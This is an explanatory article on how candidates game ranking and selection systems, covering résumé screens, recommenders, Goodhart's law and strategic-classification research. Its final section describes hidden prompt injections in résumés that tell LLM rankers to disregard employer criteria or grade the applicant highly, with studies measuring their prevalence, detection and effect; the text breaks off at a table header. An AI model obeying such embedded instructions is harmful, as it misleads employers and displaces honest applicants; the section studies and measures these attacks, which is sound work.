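# Gaming of ranking and selection systems, and the good candidates they reject

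## How a score decides who or what is selected

A ranking or selection system orders a pool of candidates and picks from the top. "Candidate" here means any person, product, song, page or paper. Employers use such systems on job applications, shops on products, and music services on songs. The systems differ in scale and in how much a rejection hurts, but they share a few parts.

### The parts of a selection system

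The people who run a ranking or selection system care about a quality they cannot observe when they choose, such as how well a job applicant would do the work or whether a particular listener would enjoy a song. They therefore measure a proxy, which is something that tends to go with that quality, such as the applicant's years of experience or the share of earlier listeners who played the song to the end.

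A candidate has features *x*, the facts that the system can record, and an unseen quality *y*. A scoring rule turns the features into a number, *s(x)*. Sometimes people write the rule by hand, giving, say, two points for a relevant degree and one for each year in a similar post. Otherwise they have a computer find the function that best matches the known outcomes of past candidates. Those recorded outcomes are usually proxies too, even though a learned score looks more objective than a handwritten one. A company seldom has a direct record of how well its employees worked, but it has their managers' annual reviews and knows who stayed.

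The last part is the cut, the score or rank below which the system rejects candidates or does not show them. A cut can be a threshold *t*, which passes every candidate with *s(x)* ≥ *t*, or a fixed number of places, which go to the top *k* candidates. Under a threshold, each candidate's outcome depends only on their own score. When places are fixed, it also depends on the other candidates' scores. If there are 50 places, an applicant who climbs from 60th to 10th pushes whoever was 50th off the list.

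### An automated résumé screen

SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of these, 39% worked in organizations that used AI in HR. Recruiting was the most common area, with 27% of organizations using AI there for tasks such as parsing résumés and matching candidates to jobs. An applicant's chance of meeting such a system is probably higher than 27%, because large employers receive more applications and are more likely to use AI. Among the largest organizations, 60% used it somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. TechRadar's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* reports that 79% of hirers in a 2026 survey by Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, used AI, typically to filter applications. Greenhouse surveyed recruiters and hiring managers, which may explain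 much of the gap between its figure and SHRM's.

A typical screen begins with a program called a parser, which turns the applicant's file into plain text and sorts it into fields for employers, dates, job titles, schools and skills. Later steps use only this text, not the page as a person would see it. Extraction can scramble a two-column layout, and it picks up white letters on a white background as readily as black ones.

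The oldest method of scoring a résumé counts how many words from the job advertisement also occur in it. A later method converts both documents into long lists of numbers, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and measures how close the two lists are. It can match "bookkeeper" to "accounts clerk", which a word count would miss. Many firms now use an LLM ranker, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that reads descriptions of candidates and orders or scores them. The employer supplies the job description, the résumé and an instruction, such as to grade the fit from 0 to 100. The Star's 2025 article *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* describes models that scan thousands of résumés and rank them by the quality of the candidate.

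In the last step, a recruiter opens a shortlist, either the top 20 applications or all those above a threshold, and may never open the rest. If so, the software has made the decision for most applicants, even if the employer describes it as an aid to human judgment. Months later the employer learns how its hires turned out and may use those outcomes to adjust the score.

### A recommender

A recommender often has to choose from millions of items for one user in a fraction of a second. No detailed model could score every item in that time, so large services split the work.

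The first stage, retrieval, uses a fast test to cut the catalog to a few hundred items. One common method gives every user and every item a list of numbers, learned from past behavior, and fetches the items whose lists are closest to the user's. A slower and more accurate model then ranks those few hundred. For each item, it estimates how likely the user is to click, watch to the end, buy or complain, then multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds the results. People at the company choose the weights, so even a learned ranking includes a rule written by hand. Two services with the same predictions will favor different videos if one gives clicks a large weight and complaints a small one, and the other does the reverse.

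The service then removes near-duplicates, inserts advertisements and shows perhaps ten items. It logs what the user does with them, and the log becomes training data for the next version of the model. A click counts as a success and scrolling past an item counts as a failure, but the log contains neither for items that the service did not show.

This pipeline has two cuts, and the first removes a much larger share of the songs. If retrieval passes 500 songs out of two million, it discards 3,999 of every 4,000. The more accurate model never scores the discarded songs, even those it would have ranked highly.

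AI assistants that answer shopping questions are a newer form of recommender. An assistant asked about running shoes searches for pages about them, reads some and names a few pairs, so it may leave out everything after the third or fourth product. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported that clicks from AI services to American retail sites rose 91% in a year, and that these visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase. Part of that advantage may come from shoppers who had already decided to buy before they asked. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) pointed out that Adobe sells a product to companies that want to appear in AI answers, and that it did not give the share of all visits that came from AI. The data therefore show fast growth from a base of unknown size. In a survey by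 the company Impact, cited in EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026), 69% of American consumers planned to use AI in their holiday shopping, which gives a rough idea of its reach.

### False acceptance and false rejection

Any cutoff can produce two kinds of error. A false acceptance is when a candidate who gets through turns out to be poor, and a false rejection is when a candidate who is turned away would have turned out good.

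Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job, that 100 of them would do it well, and that the screen sends 50 to interview, 30 of whom are good. (The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reports the same interview rate, five applications in 100, from Greenhouse's survey.) The screen has made 20 false acceptances and 70 false rejections. Even a perfectly accurate score would have rejected 50 good applicants, since there were only 50 interview places. The other 20 lost their places to the 20 weak applicants who got through.

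The interviewers meet those 20 weak applicants and complain about them. They can work out that the screen was right about 60% of the people it passed, but not that it missed 70% of the good applicants, because they don't know how many of the 950 people nobody met were good. If the pool had held only 35 good applicants, the screen would have missed just five, and the interviews would have gone the same way.

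Selectors are also more likely to feel the effects of a bad selection than of a wrong rejection. A manager has to deal with a bad hire, and the log records when a listener skips a dull song. When a good applicant is rejected, they go to work somewhere else, and the employer rarely learns of the mistake. A false rejection occasionally comes to light, as when a novel that one publisher turned down sells a million copies for another, but such cases are too few and too unusual to be used to estimate an error rate.

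Almost 90% of the 1,347 recruiters and managers in the Greenhouse survey said they had probably rejected real applications because they believed AI had generated them. That figure doesn't show how many applicants were rejected this way. Of the British and Irish employers who already used AI interviews, 36% said they had found strong candidates they would otherwise have missed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*. Greenhouse promotes AI interviews as the remedy, so it has an interest in this result. Still, the result is what one would expect if ordinary screening wrongly rejects many good candidates, because employers who considered more people would then find more good ones.

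Some false rejections are near misses, where a slightly different résumé or a slightly lower cutoff would have changed the result. Others involve unanticipated good candidates, meaning those whose merits lie in features, or combinations of features, that the designers and the training data did not cover.

Suppose a company screens applicants for network engineering jobs with a model trained on its hires of the past ten years, nearly all of whom took a computing degree and started on a help desk. One applicant has spent eight years maintaining the radar and satellite links of merchant ships, often alone and with whatever parts were on board. She would be excellent at the job. If the score is a weighted sum of features, *s(x)* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, then the degree and the help desk experience have positive weights, and she has neither. Her years at sea add nothing because no earlier hire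 had such experience, so there is no basis in the data for giving it a nonzero weight. Her score is low even though the software worked as its designers intended and no other applicant cheated. An LLM ranker is trained on a wider range of material and may recognize the overlap between her work and the job. But it may also mark her down if the employer has instructed it to grade everyone against a list of required qualifications.

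### Gaming and improvement

Candidates often know or guess what a score depends on, and they respond. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with an example from school admissions. Studies have found that children do better at school when their parents own more books, so the number of books at home could help a model predict school success. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can raise their child's score by buying books that nobody will read.

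This is gaming, which means changing the inputs to a score without changing the quality the score stands for. If the parents bought the same books and read them with their child every evening, and the child became a better student, that would be improvement, which raises the score by raising the underlying quality. The model receives the same count in both cases. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives a similar example with school grades, which predict success at college. A student can raise their grades by taking easier classes without becoming better prepared for college.

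Writers disagree about what counts as gaming. Hardt and colleagues use the word only for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules, and model gaming as a contest in which candidates spend resources to alter their features. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, also distinguish gaming from outright lying, but note that it has no single accepted definition. For ranking systems, a wider definition that includes dishonesty and rule-breaking is more useful, because an invented qualification raises a score just as much as a permitted trick does.

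Gaming also doesn't prove that a candidate is bad. The child whose parents stocked the attic may be a gifted student, and a school that turned away every such family would wrongly reject some good students.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The idea that a proxy gets worse once people act on it is usually called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist at the Bank of England, put it forward half in jest in 1975. Central banks had found a seemingly steady relation between the amount of money in an economy, people's incomes and interest rates, and they hoped to use it to set policy. In the early 1970s the relation broke down in most developed countries, and it nearly always broke down worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its guide. As Goodhart (2006) later worded it, an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone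 puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown in Britain to a 1971 reform that encouraged banks to compete for deposits. Banks began to offer better interest rates, customers moved their money, and the old equation no longer fitted, though nobody had set out to cheat.

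The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the shorter version that most people know in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following Hoskin (1996), who had written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's own example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one.

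In Goodhart's wording, a relation between two quantities tends to fail when a policymaker relies on it, whereas in Strathern's, a single measure always stops being a good measure once somebody adopts it as a target. Goodhart's wording fits a selection system better, because such a system relies on a relation between features and outcomes and puts pressure on that relation by selecting on it. His wording is also more cautious. A proxy under pressure may lose only part of its value, and the loss has to be measured case by case.

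Campbell's law came out of the study of social programs. In the mid-1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a numerical indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his cases was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to the gains in the pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores no longer showed what the pupils knew, and the lessons got worse. Neither Goodhart's wording nor Strathern's includes this harm to the activity being measured.

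Later writers have split Goodhart's law into four variants, only one of which involves people working against the measure. Manheim illustrates the difference with a classroom where students who sit near the front usually get better grades. If the teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the link between seat and grade will probably vanish, though no student has done anything to cause this. If the teacher instead announces that part of the grade will depend on where students sit, they will compete for the front row, and grades will become a less accurate measure of what they have learned.

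## Why candidates game a known rule, and who pays when the rule is made stricter

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when the people being judged can change their features, with some effort or expense, once they know the rule. A student in Manheim's classroom can weigh the extra marks for a front-row seat against the trouble of arriving early, and a teacher who expects this can choose the rule with it in mind. Much of the work examines one remedy, a stricter rule, and who is made worse off by it.

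### The game between selector and candidate

Hardt and colleagues gave the subject its standard form, a game in which two players move in turn. The selector goes first and publishes a rule *f*, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. A candidate with true features *x* reads the rule and may then present different features *y*, at a cost *c(x, y)* that both players know. The candidate picks whatever leaves the most after the cost:

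Δ(*x*) = the *y* that maximizes *f(y)* − *c(x, y)*

Going from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1) is a gain of 2, so a rejected candidate's best response is to change its features if it can reach an acceptable set at a cost below 2, and otherwise to stay put. A candidate the rule already accepts does nothing. The selector wants the final decision to match the candidate's true class before any faking, so it has to choose *f* by working out which features candidates will end up with.

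How hard that is depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues call a cost function separable if it has the form *c(x, y)* = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}. In the simplest case, each set of features has a price, and a candidate who moves to a new set pays the difference between the new price and the old one. A family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books, and getting rid of books is free.

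With costs like these, candidates who game will choose the acceptable features that cost least, so the selector loses nothing by also accepting all features that cost more. A single cutoff on cost therefore works as well as any other rule, and the selector only has to decide where to set it. The selector can do this by testing each possible cutoff on past candidates whose true class is known, allowing for the 2 units of cost that every candidate is willing to bear. Hardt and colleagues proved that this method needs only a moderate amount of data and computing time, and that its accuracy can come as close as desired to the best any rule can achieve against candidates who game. It works even when the true line between good and bad candidates is too intricate for a computer to learn efficiently, because gaming blurs the fine distinctions anyway.

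That result may not reassure unusual candidates much, since even the best achievable accuracy may be poor. If a good candidate and a bad one start with features that are equally hard to attain, they can make the same changes, and no rule in this model can separate them.

Hardt and colleagues proved that, for cost functions in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even when the costs behave like ordinary distances and the selector knows every candidate's true class. A version of the method still works if candidates have *k* separate ways to game and choose the lowest-cost one, but its running time grows exponentially with *k*. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, call separable costs a somewhat restrictive assumption and note that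 more recent work measures cost by the distance between true and presented features.

Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had only a rough estimate of how hard gaming was. Spam is a favorable case, though, because gaming is hardest for the bad candidates. A spammer who removes the link to a malicious site defeats the purpose of the message. The same may not be true of job applicants, since a weak applicant may find it as easy as a strong one to add a line to a résumé.

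### What happens when the selector raises the cut

Suppose 1,000 applicants are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, with ten in each one-point band. The 400 at 60 or above are good enough. An honest application earns a score equal to the applicant's quality, but 80% of applicants at each level of quality can and will fake up to 15 extra points if that gets them in.

With the cut at 60, the rule rejects no good applicant, but 150 unqualified applicants are within 15 points below it, and the 120 of them who fake get in. A selector who foresees this can raise the cut to 75, which nobody below 60 can reach even by faking. Of the 150 good applicants between 60 and 75, the 30 who do not fake are now rejected, and the other 120 get in only by faking. An applicant with a quality of 62, who would have got in honestly under the old cut, now has to fake 13 points.

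Total errors have still fallen from 120 to 30, but that improvement depends on how many people fake. The table gives false acceptances plus false rejections at four cuts, for three shares of fakers.

| Cut | 80% fake | 50% fake | 20% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 120 + 0 = 120 | 75 + 0 = 75 | 30 + 0 = 30 |
| 65 | 80 + 10 = 90 | 50 + 25 = 75 | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| 70 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 25 + 50 = 75 | 10 + 80 = 90 |
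| 75 | 0 + 30 = 30 | 0 + 75 = 75 | 0 + 120 = 120 |

If a share *p* of applicants fake, each extra point on the cut removes 10*p* false acceptances and adds 10(1 − *p*) false rejections. When half fake, the two cancel, and the total stays at 75 at every cut from 60 to 75. All the selector does by raising the cut is replace unqualified people who got in with qualified people who did not. When fewer than half fake, a stricter cut makes the selection less accurate. (The break-even point of exactly one half comes from the even spread of quality and from counting both errors equally.)

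The selector sees only the people it admits, so raising the cut to 75 looks like a complete success in all three columns, even though it quadruples the number of mistakes in the last one.

### Social burden

Even when a stricter cut improves accuracy, it makes acceptance more costly for good candidates. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measures this as the social burden, the average cost to qualified candidates of gaining acceptance under a given rule. It counts what each of them would have to spend, whether or not they spend it. In the example, if faking one point costs everyone one unit, the burden is zero at a cut of 60. At 75, the 150 good applicants below the cut need 7.5 points on average and the other 250 need none, so the burden is about 2.8 units per good applicant.

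Milli and colleagues proved that, under broad conditions, any gain in accuracy over the rule that would be best if nobody gamed raises the social burden. They assume that a candidate must spend effort or money to look more likely to be good, and more for a bigger rise, but nothing to look worse. Any rule then has the same effect as a threshold τ on the probability that a candidate is good, given their features. If nobody gamed, the most accurate threshold would be 0.5, because it accepts exactly those who are more likely good than bad. Once people game, a lower threshold cannot help, since it only lets in more candidates who are probably bad, so a selector can improve accuracy only by going above 0.5. A higher threshold never takes a qualified candidate less effort or money to reach, and if it changes the selector's accuracy, it takes some of them more, which raises the social burden.

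The selector's best threshold, τ*, is the highest one that a candidate with a probability of 0.5 can still just reach. Everyone above 0.5 can reach it too, and nobody below can. The selector therefore accepts the same people it would have accepted without gaming, but the good candidates between 0.5 and τ* have had to spend resources to get in.

Earlier work mostly considered the two extremes of ignoring gaming or defending against it fully. Milli and colleagues argue that the right threshold will often lie in between. After a natural disaster, for instance, the people who need aid are the least able to spend effort on looking needier, yet false claims use up supplies. In the worked example with 80% faking, a threshold of 70 achieves two-thirds of the possible reduction in errors with less than half the burden, because the burden grows with the square of the increase in the threshold.

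The burden also falls unevenly. One group's good members may tend to look less promising on the measured features than the other's. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in a job application, which may suggest carelessness in a native speaker but not in someone writing in a second language. Or the two groups may start with the same features, but one faces higher costs of changing them. Milli and colleagues proved that the gap between the groups' burdens grows in both cases as the threshold rises, though the first case needs a further condition, which common cost functions meet. If every change costs one group κ times as much as the other, the gap is κ − 1 times the other group's burden.

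Good applicants can also be rejected because faking is harder for them. Suppose 1,000 more applicants have the same spread of quality and are all willing to fake, but each can add only 7.5 points. At a cut of 75, those with quality between 60 and 67.5 cannot reach it, so the rule rejects 75 good applicants from this group. It would reject none from a group that could add 15 points. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan found a similar pattern at about the same time. Milli and colleagues report that in Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan's model, the selector's best rule made only false rejections in the disadvantaged group and only false acceptances in the advantaged one, and a subsidy for the disadvantaged group could leave everybody worse off.

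Milli and colleagues illustrated the effect with 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Assuming that raising a score by one point is equally hard for everyone, the gap in burden between the two groups widened as the lender's cutoff rose, and it widened faster if raising a score was harder for Black borrowers. The difference in scores comes from the data, but the researchers assumed how hard scores are to raise and did not observe borrowers gaming them. The case study therefore supports the direction of the effect but does not measure its size.

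*Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) showed that requiring a rule to select the same share of each group need not equalize the burden of gaming it. The rejected members of one group may be further from the threshold or find each step towards it harder. The paper proposed also limiting the gap in burden directly, which lowered the minority group's burden on credit and income data.

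### When places are limited

Now suppose the number of places is fixed at 400, and they go to the highest scorers among the 1,000 applicants. If 80% of applicants fake, the lowest successful score rises to 72, although nobody decided to raise it. Fakers with a quality above 57 get in, including 24 who are not good enough. Because there are only as many places as good applicants, these 24 displace 24 good ones, who are honest applicants with a quality between 60 and 72.

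If everyone faked equally well, the right 400 people would still get in. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2022) proves a general version of this. In its model, an applicant's score is the product of a skill factor and an effort factor, and the same amount of effort is equally burdensome for everyone. More skilled applicants need less effort to reach any given score, so if a score is worth the effort for a weaker applicant, it is also worth it for a stronger one. In equilibrium, everyone has the same chance of admission as if nobody had made any effort. Applicants above the cutoff still have to make the effort, because otherwise someone just below would overtake them. The effort in this model is not entirely wasted, since it raises scores that the school values, which makes it more like studying for a test than inventing a qualification.

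The school can reduce the pressure by leaving part of the decision to chance. If it has room for 20% of applicants, it could draw lots among the top 40%, giving each a 50% chance, instead of admitting the top 20% outright. Liu and colleagues found that a lottery among all applicants is best for the applicants as a whole, because nobody then has a reason to strain for a higher score. Among rules with a single cutoff, admitting the top scorers outright is best for the school. A rule with two cutoffs and three levels of chance can sometimes be even better for the school when a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest, because it makes those few compete harder.

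The reassuring result about ranks fails when applicants have unequal resources. Liu and colleagues modeled one group as having an environment in which the same skill and effort produce a higher score. Competition then preserves a ranking that already includes this advantage. In a middle band of skill, applicants from the favored group have a chance of admission, while equally skilled applicants from the other group have none. Above that band, both groups have the same chance, but the disadvantaged applicants work harder for it. Drawing lots from a wider pool narrows the difference in effort and, for many distributions of skill, admits more of the disadvantaged group.

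In that model more effort reliably brings a higher score. *Less competition, more meritocracy?* (Fang and Noe, 2018) studies contestants who can also gamble. Each contestant is either strong or weak, which fixes their average performance, but they can spread their results around that average as widely as they like. Suppose strong contestants average 2 and weak ones average 1. A weak contestant who plays safe will lose to most strong ones. A weak contestant who gambles, matching a strong contestant's performance half the time and scoring zero otherwise, keeps the same average and gets half of a strong contestant's chance of winning.

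Whether a weak contestant should gamble depends on how competitive the contest is. If there are plenty of places, a weak contestant does better to play safe and compete with other weak ones for the places the strong don't take. The weak start to gamble when few such places remain, either because there are few places overall or because there are many contestants. Once they do, the odds that a winner is strong depend only on the ratio of abilities and on how common strong contestants are.

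Fang and Noe used the averages above to work through a contest with eight people, each equally likely to be strong or weak. If one place went to the ablest person, the winner would be strong 99.6% of the time. In the contest, a winner is strong 66.7% of the time, whether there is one place or five. A designer who gains one unit from each strong winner and loses one from each weak winner would offer four places with perfect knowledge of ability, but should offer six in the contest. The sixth place will probably go to a weak contestant, but with six places the weak stop gambling, and almost all the strong get in.

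Adding contestants to an already hard contest does not raise the quality of the winners, and can lower it if the newcomers are weaker on average. Fang and Noe therefore see a case for considering only insiders for a post such as chief executive, even though an excluded outsider might be better than any of them. Under this restriction, the selector also wrongly rejects some candidates, without ever evaluating them.

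Gambling in the model is free and almost unlimited, which fits a fund manager choosing investments better than a person filling in a form. Fang and Noe cite evidence that fund managers, and professionals in laboratory experiments, take more risks when competition is intense. In a screening system, a comparable gamble might be rebuilding a whole application around a guess at what the software rewards.

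### Rules that reward improvement

Raising the cut makes sense only if the extra points are fake, and the selector cannot tell whether they are, because the scores are the same either way. Suppose the 80% raise their scores by real work, so that someone who gains 15 points becomes 15 points better. With the cut at 60, the 120 applicants who rise above it are now good enough and no longer count as false acceptances, so the rule selects 520 good people. With the cut at 75, those 120 could not reach it and would not try. The rule would then select 370 people and reject 30 who were good from the start.

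A better approach is to choose what to score so that improvement raises a candidate's score more than gaming does. Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to a written test, and an hour of practicing test tricks adds three. Students who care only about the score will practice tricks. If the school adds an oral exam on which an hour of study adds three points and tricks add none, an hour of study adds five points in total, and the same students will study. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) examines how to design rules that create such incentives. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) describes that paper as treating some strategic effort as good for both sides. Milli and colleagues, whose model covers only gaming, accept that a burden on good candidates may be justified if the same rule helps weaker ones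 become good.

To design a rule like this, the selector has to know which features cause the outcome it wants. According to Laufer and colleagues, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) used that causal link to distinguish improvement from gaming. Records of past candidates can show that good students come from homes with many books, but a school would need an experiment, or something close to one, to learn whether giving a family books makes the child a better student. A selector who guesses wrong will reward gaming or discourage improvement.

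### When candidates do not respond as the model predicts

All of these results depend on candidates knowing the rule and responding in the way that serves them best. Milli and colleagues doubt that people do this, which is partly why they defined the burden as the effort or money candidates would have to spend, not what they actually spend. They suggest that where knowledge of a rule spreads slowly, the selector should raise the threshold gradually as people learn to game it.

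*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that candidates are perfectly rational. It models them using prospect theory, an account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people choose under risk. These candidates feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, give too much weight to small chances, and judge outcomes against a personal reference point, such as a rough guess at their current standing. As a result, some don't game the rule even when they would benefit, and others game it more than is worthwhile.

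Lv and colleagues call it "over-defense" when a selector raises the cut to guard against gaming that doesn't happen. Good candidates who would have passed the old cut are then rejected. The last column of the table shows an example. A selector who expects 80% to fake raises the cut to 75, but only 20% do, so the selector rejects 120 good applicants to keep out 30 unqualified ones. The opposite mistake, "under-defense", lets in bad candidates who game more than the selector expected.

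In tests on several standard datasets, a classifier built for ideal candidates lost accuracy when the simulated candidates had these biases. On the Adult income dataset, its accuracy dropped from 78.5% to 72.4%. A classifier built with the biases in mind reached 81.5% on the biased candidates, but only 75.3% on ideal ones. Its advantage on biased candidates is unsurprising, because they were simulated using the same psychological ideas as the classifier. The experiments show that a wrong assumption about candidates' behavior reduces accuracy, but they do not show how real applicants behave. Lv and colleagues cite user studies by Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2025) as evidence that people depart substantially from the best response.

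The right cut depends on how many people game and by how much, and both are hard for a selector to observe. If the share of fakers is uncertain, a moderate cut limits the damage from guessing wrong. In the worked example, a cut of 67.5 produces 75 errors whatever the share.

### When gaming is blameworthy

Words such as "cheating" and "gaming the system" suggest that the candidate is at fault. Laufer and colleagues argue that this depends on whether the selection deserves respect. They add society to the usual two parties, the candidate and the selector, and distinguish between what society wants the selection to find, what the selector wants, and what the test rewards.

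Laufer and colleagues' main example is a law student from a modest background who takes golf lessons because partners at elite firms like to talk about golf. The lessons do not make her a better lawyer, so taking them counts as gaming under Miller, Milli and Hardt's definition. But if the firm values golf because it is associated with being white, male and well-off, she is an able lawyer getting past a test that should not exist. Laufer and colleagues consider this ethically acceptable. An applicant with a weak record who lies about their experience also passes a test they would otherwise have failed, but in that case both the firm and society lose.

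Keswani and Celis likewise treat gaming as a form of recourse, a way for people to correct a wrong decision about them. The good applicants in the worked example who fake their way past a cut of 75 are in this position, because they are good enough but would be rejected if they applied honestly.

Gaming can harm other candidates, which is an objection to it even when the selector is at fault. Hossain and colleagues included this harm in their model by subtracting a further term from each candidate's payoff for everyone else's gaming. If all parents buy books, the price of books goes up, and if many applicants claim to be top of their class, a university may start auditing everybody. The harm is more direct when places are limited. The 24 honest applicants who lost their places to fakers had no part in designing the rule. A good applicant who fakes to get past an unfair cut has a reasonable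 complaint against the selector, but with only 400 places, they may displace someone just as good who told the truth.

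## Hidden text in job applications and research papers

Adding text that software reads but people don't see is one of the easiest ways to fake a better job application. It takes a few minutes, and the applicant can send the same file to every employer. Researchers have also hidden text in their papers, hoping that a reviewer would give the paper to a chatbot.

### Why software reads what people cannot see

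A PDF file stores a document's characters along with instructions for drawing them, such as font, size, color and position. A viewer uses these instructions to display the page. The parser in a résumé screen extracts only the words, so it ignores most of the instructions. It therefore picks up text that a person can't see or read, including white letters on a white page, tiny letters, letters beyond the edge of the page and letters underneath a picture.

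Some applicants use hidden text to add keywords and credentials, such as lists of skills, jobs they never held, certificates, or requirements copied from the advertisement. These can raise an applicant's score under any method that counts or compares words, including methods that employers used long before language models.

Other applicants hide instructions addressed to a language model. They may tell it to disregard the employer's criteria or grade them highly, or claim that they have already passed. These instructions have little effect on software that counts words, but they can sway an LLM ranker because the model receives the employer's request and the résumé as one run of text and can't reliably tell which sentences to obey and which only to assess.

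### How many résumés contain hidden text

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues made the first large count of prompt injections in résumés. They searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company. Of these, 83,277 had passed through its applicant-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

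The researchers built two detectors. The first uses layout rules to flag tiny type, letters close in color to their background, and text that leaves almost no ink on the page. These rules flag about 2% of résumés. A language model then assesses only the flagged passages to determine whether someone meant to manipulate the screening. The second detector gives a model that can read images a picture of each page and the extracted text, and has it list whatever appears in the text but not in the picture.

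Both detectors processed 62,029 of the résumés, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Deliberate hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Layout detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks, Zhang and colleagues estimated that 86% of the layout detector's flags were correct, compared with 93% of the page comparison's. They used the layout detector for the full count because it would cost about $20 in model fees, while the page comparison would cost $2,680.

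The detectors flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in the applicant-matching data and 0.91% in the longer record. About one flag in seven was probably wrong, so 0.9% is a safer minimum than the 1% that Zhang and colleagues call a conservative lower bound. The maximum is much less certain. None of the 100 unflagged résumés checked had hidden text, but up to about 3% of all unflagged résumés could still contain it. If the rate were that high, the detectors would have missed more hidden text than they found.

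More than 90% of the flagged résumés hid only keywords or credentials, most often lists of skills. Based on the shares that Zhang and colleagues report, roughly 140 résumés, or about one in 1,400, contained instructions. Most of those combined several tactics, and all used readable language rather than the computer-generated strings of near-nonsense found in much academic work on attacking language models.

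This mix explains why general-purpose detectors did badly on résumés. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. One detector caught seven of the 100 and another caught five. The third caught 87 but also flagged more than 9,000 honest résumés. A detector can't tell a hidden list of skills from a visible one unless it can compare the text with the page.

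The evidence that the practice is growing is weaker than it first appears. In the longer record, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the applicant-matching data, it fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they tested neither idea. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Since the share was falling, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold, so the increase came from more applications rather than a greater readiness to cheat.

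The rate is much higher at ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, which detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star. Part of the gap may come from what each company counts. At hireEZ, the layout rules alone flagged about twice as many résumés as the full detector, because page designs and file conversion can also produce invisible text. That would explain only a twofold difference, and the gap is about tenfold. ManpowerGroup may also attract different applicants, but the rest of the gap is hard to explain without details of its method. Greenhouse's estimate for the first half of 2025, also in The Star, was 1%, which matches hireEZ's.

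Surveys give higher numbers still. In one that Greenhouse published later in 2025, 41% of 1,200 American job seekers admitted to using hidden text, and 52% of the others said they were considering it. The survey figure should be higher than a detector's, because surveys count people who have ever used hidden text and detectors count files. But if everyone sent the same number of applications, a rate of 1% would mean that the 41% hid text in only about one in 40 of theirs. That would be strange, since hidden text stays in a file until somebody removes it. Many respondents probably counted other practices, such as adding visible keywords or having a chatbot tailor the résumé. Employers' answers are no easier to interpret. Fortune (2025) reports that 65% of American hiring managers had caught applicants using AI deceptively, but that figure combines hidden prompts with deepfakes and with answers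 read from an AI-written script.

### Whether it improves a candidate's chances

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested how far one added sentence can move a candidate in a ranking. They had two models rank pools of ten invented résumés for an IT support job, all written from the same template and differing only in years of experience. They then added a sentence that either praised the candidate or instructed the model to prefer that candidate over the others. The models received only text, so the researchers did not hide the sentence on a page.

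In some pools, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In others, the five stronger candidates had ten years and the five weaker ones had five years. The table gives the average number of places one candidate gained when nobody else added anything.

| Candidate | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, order | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, order |
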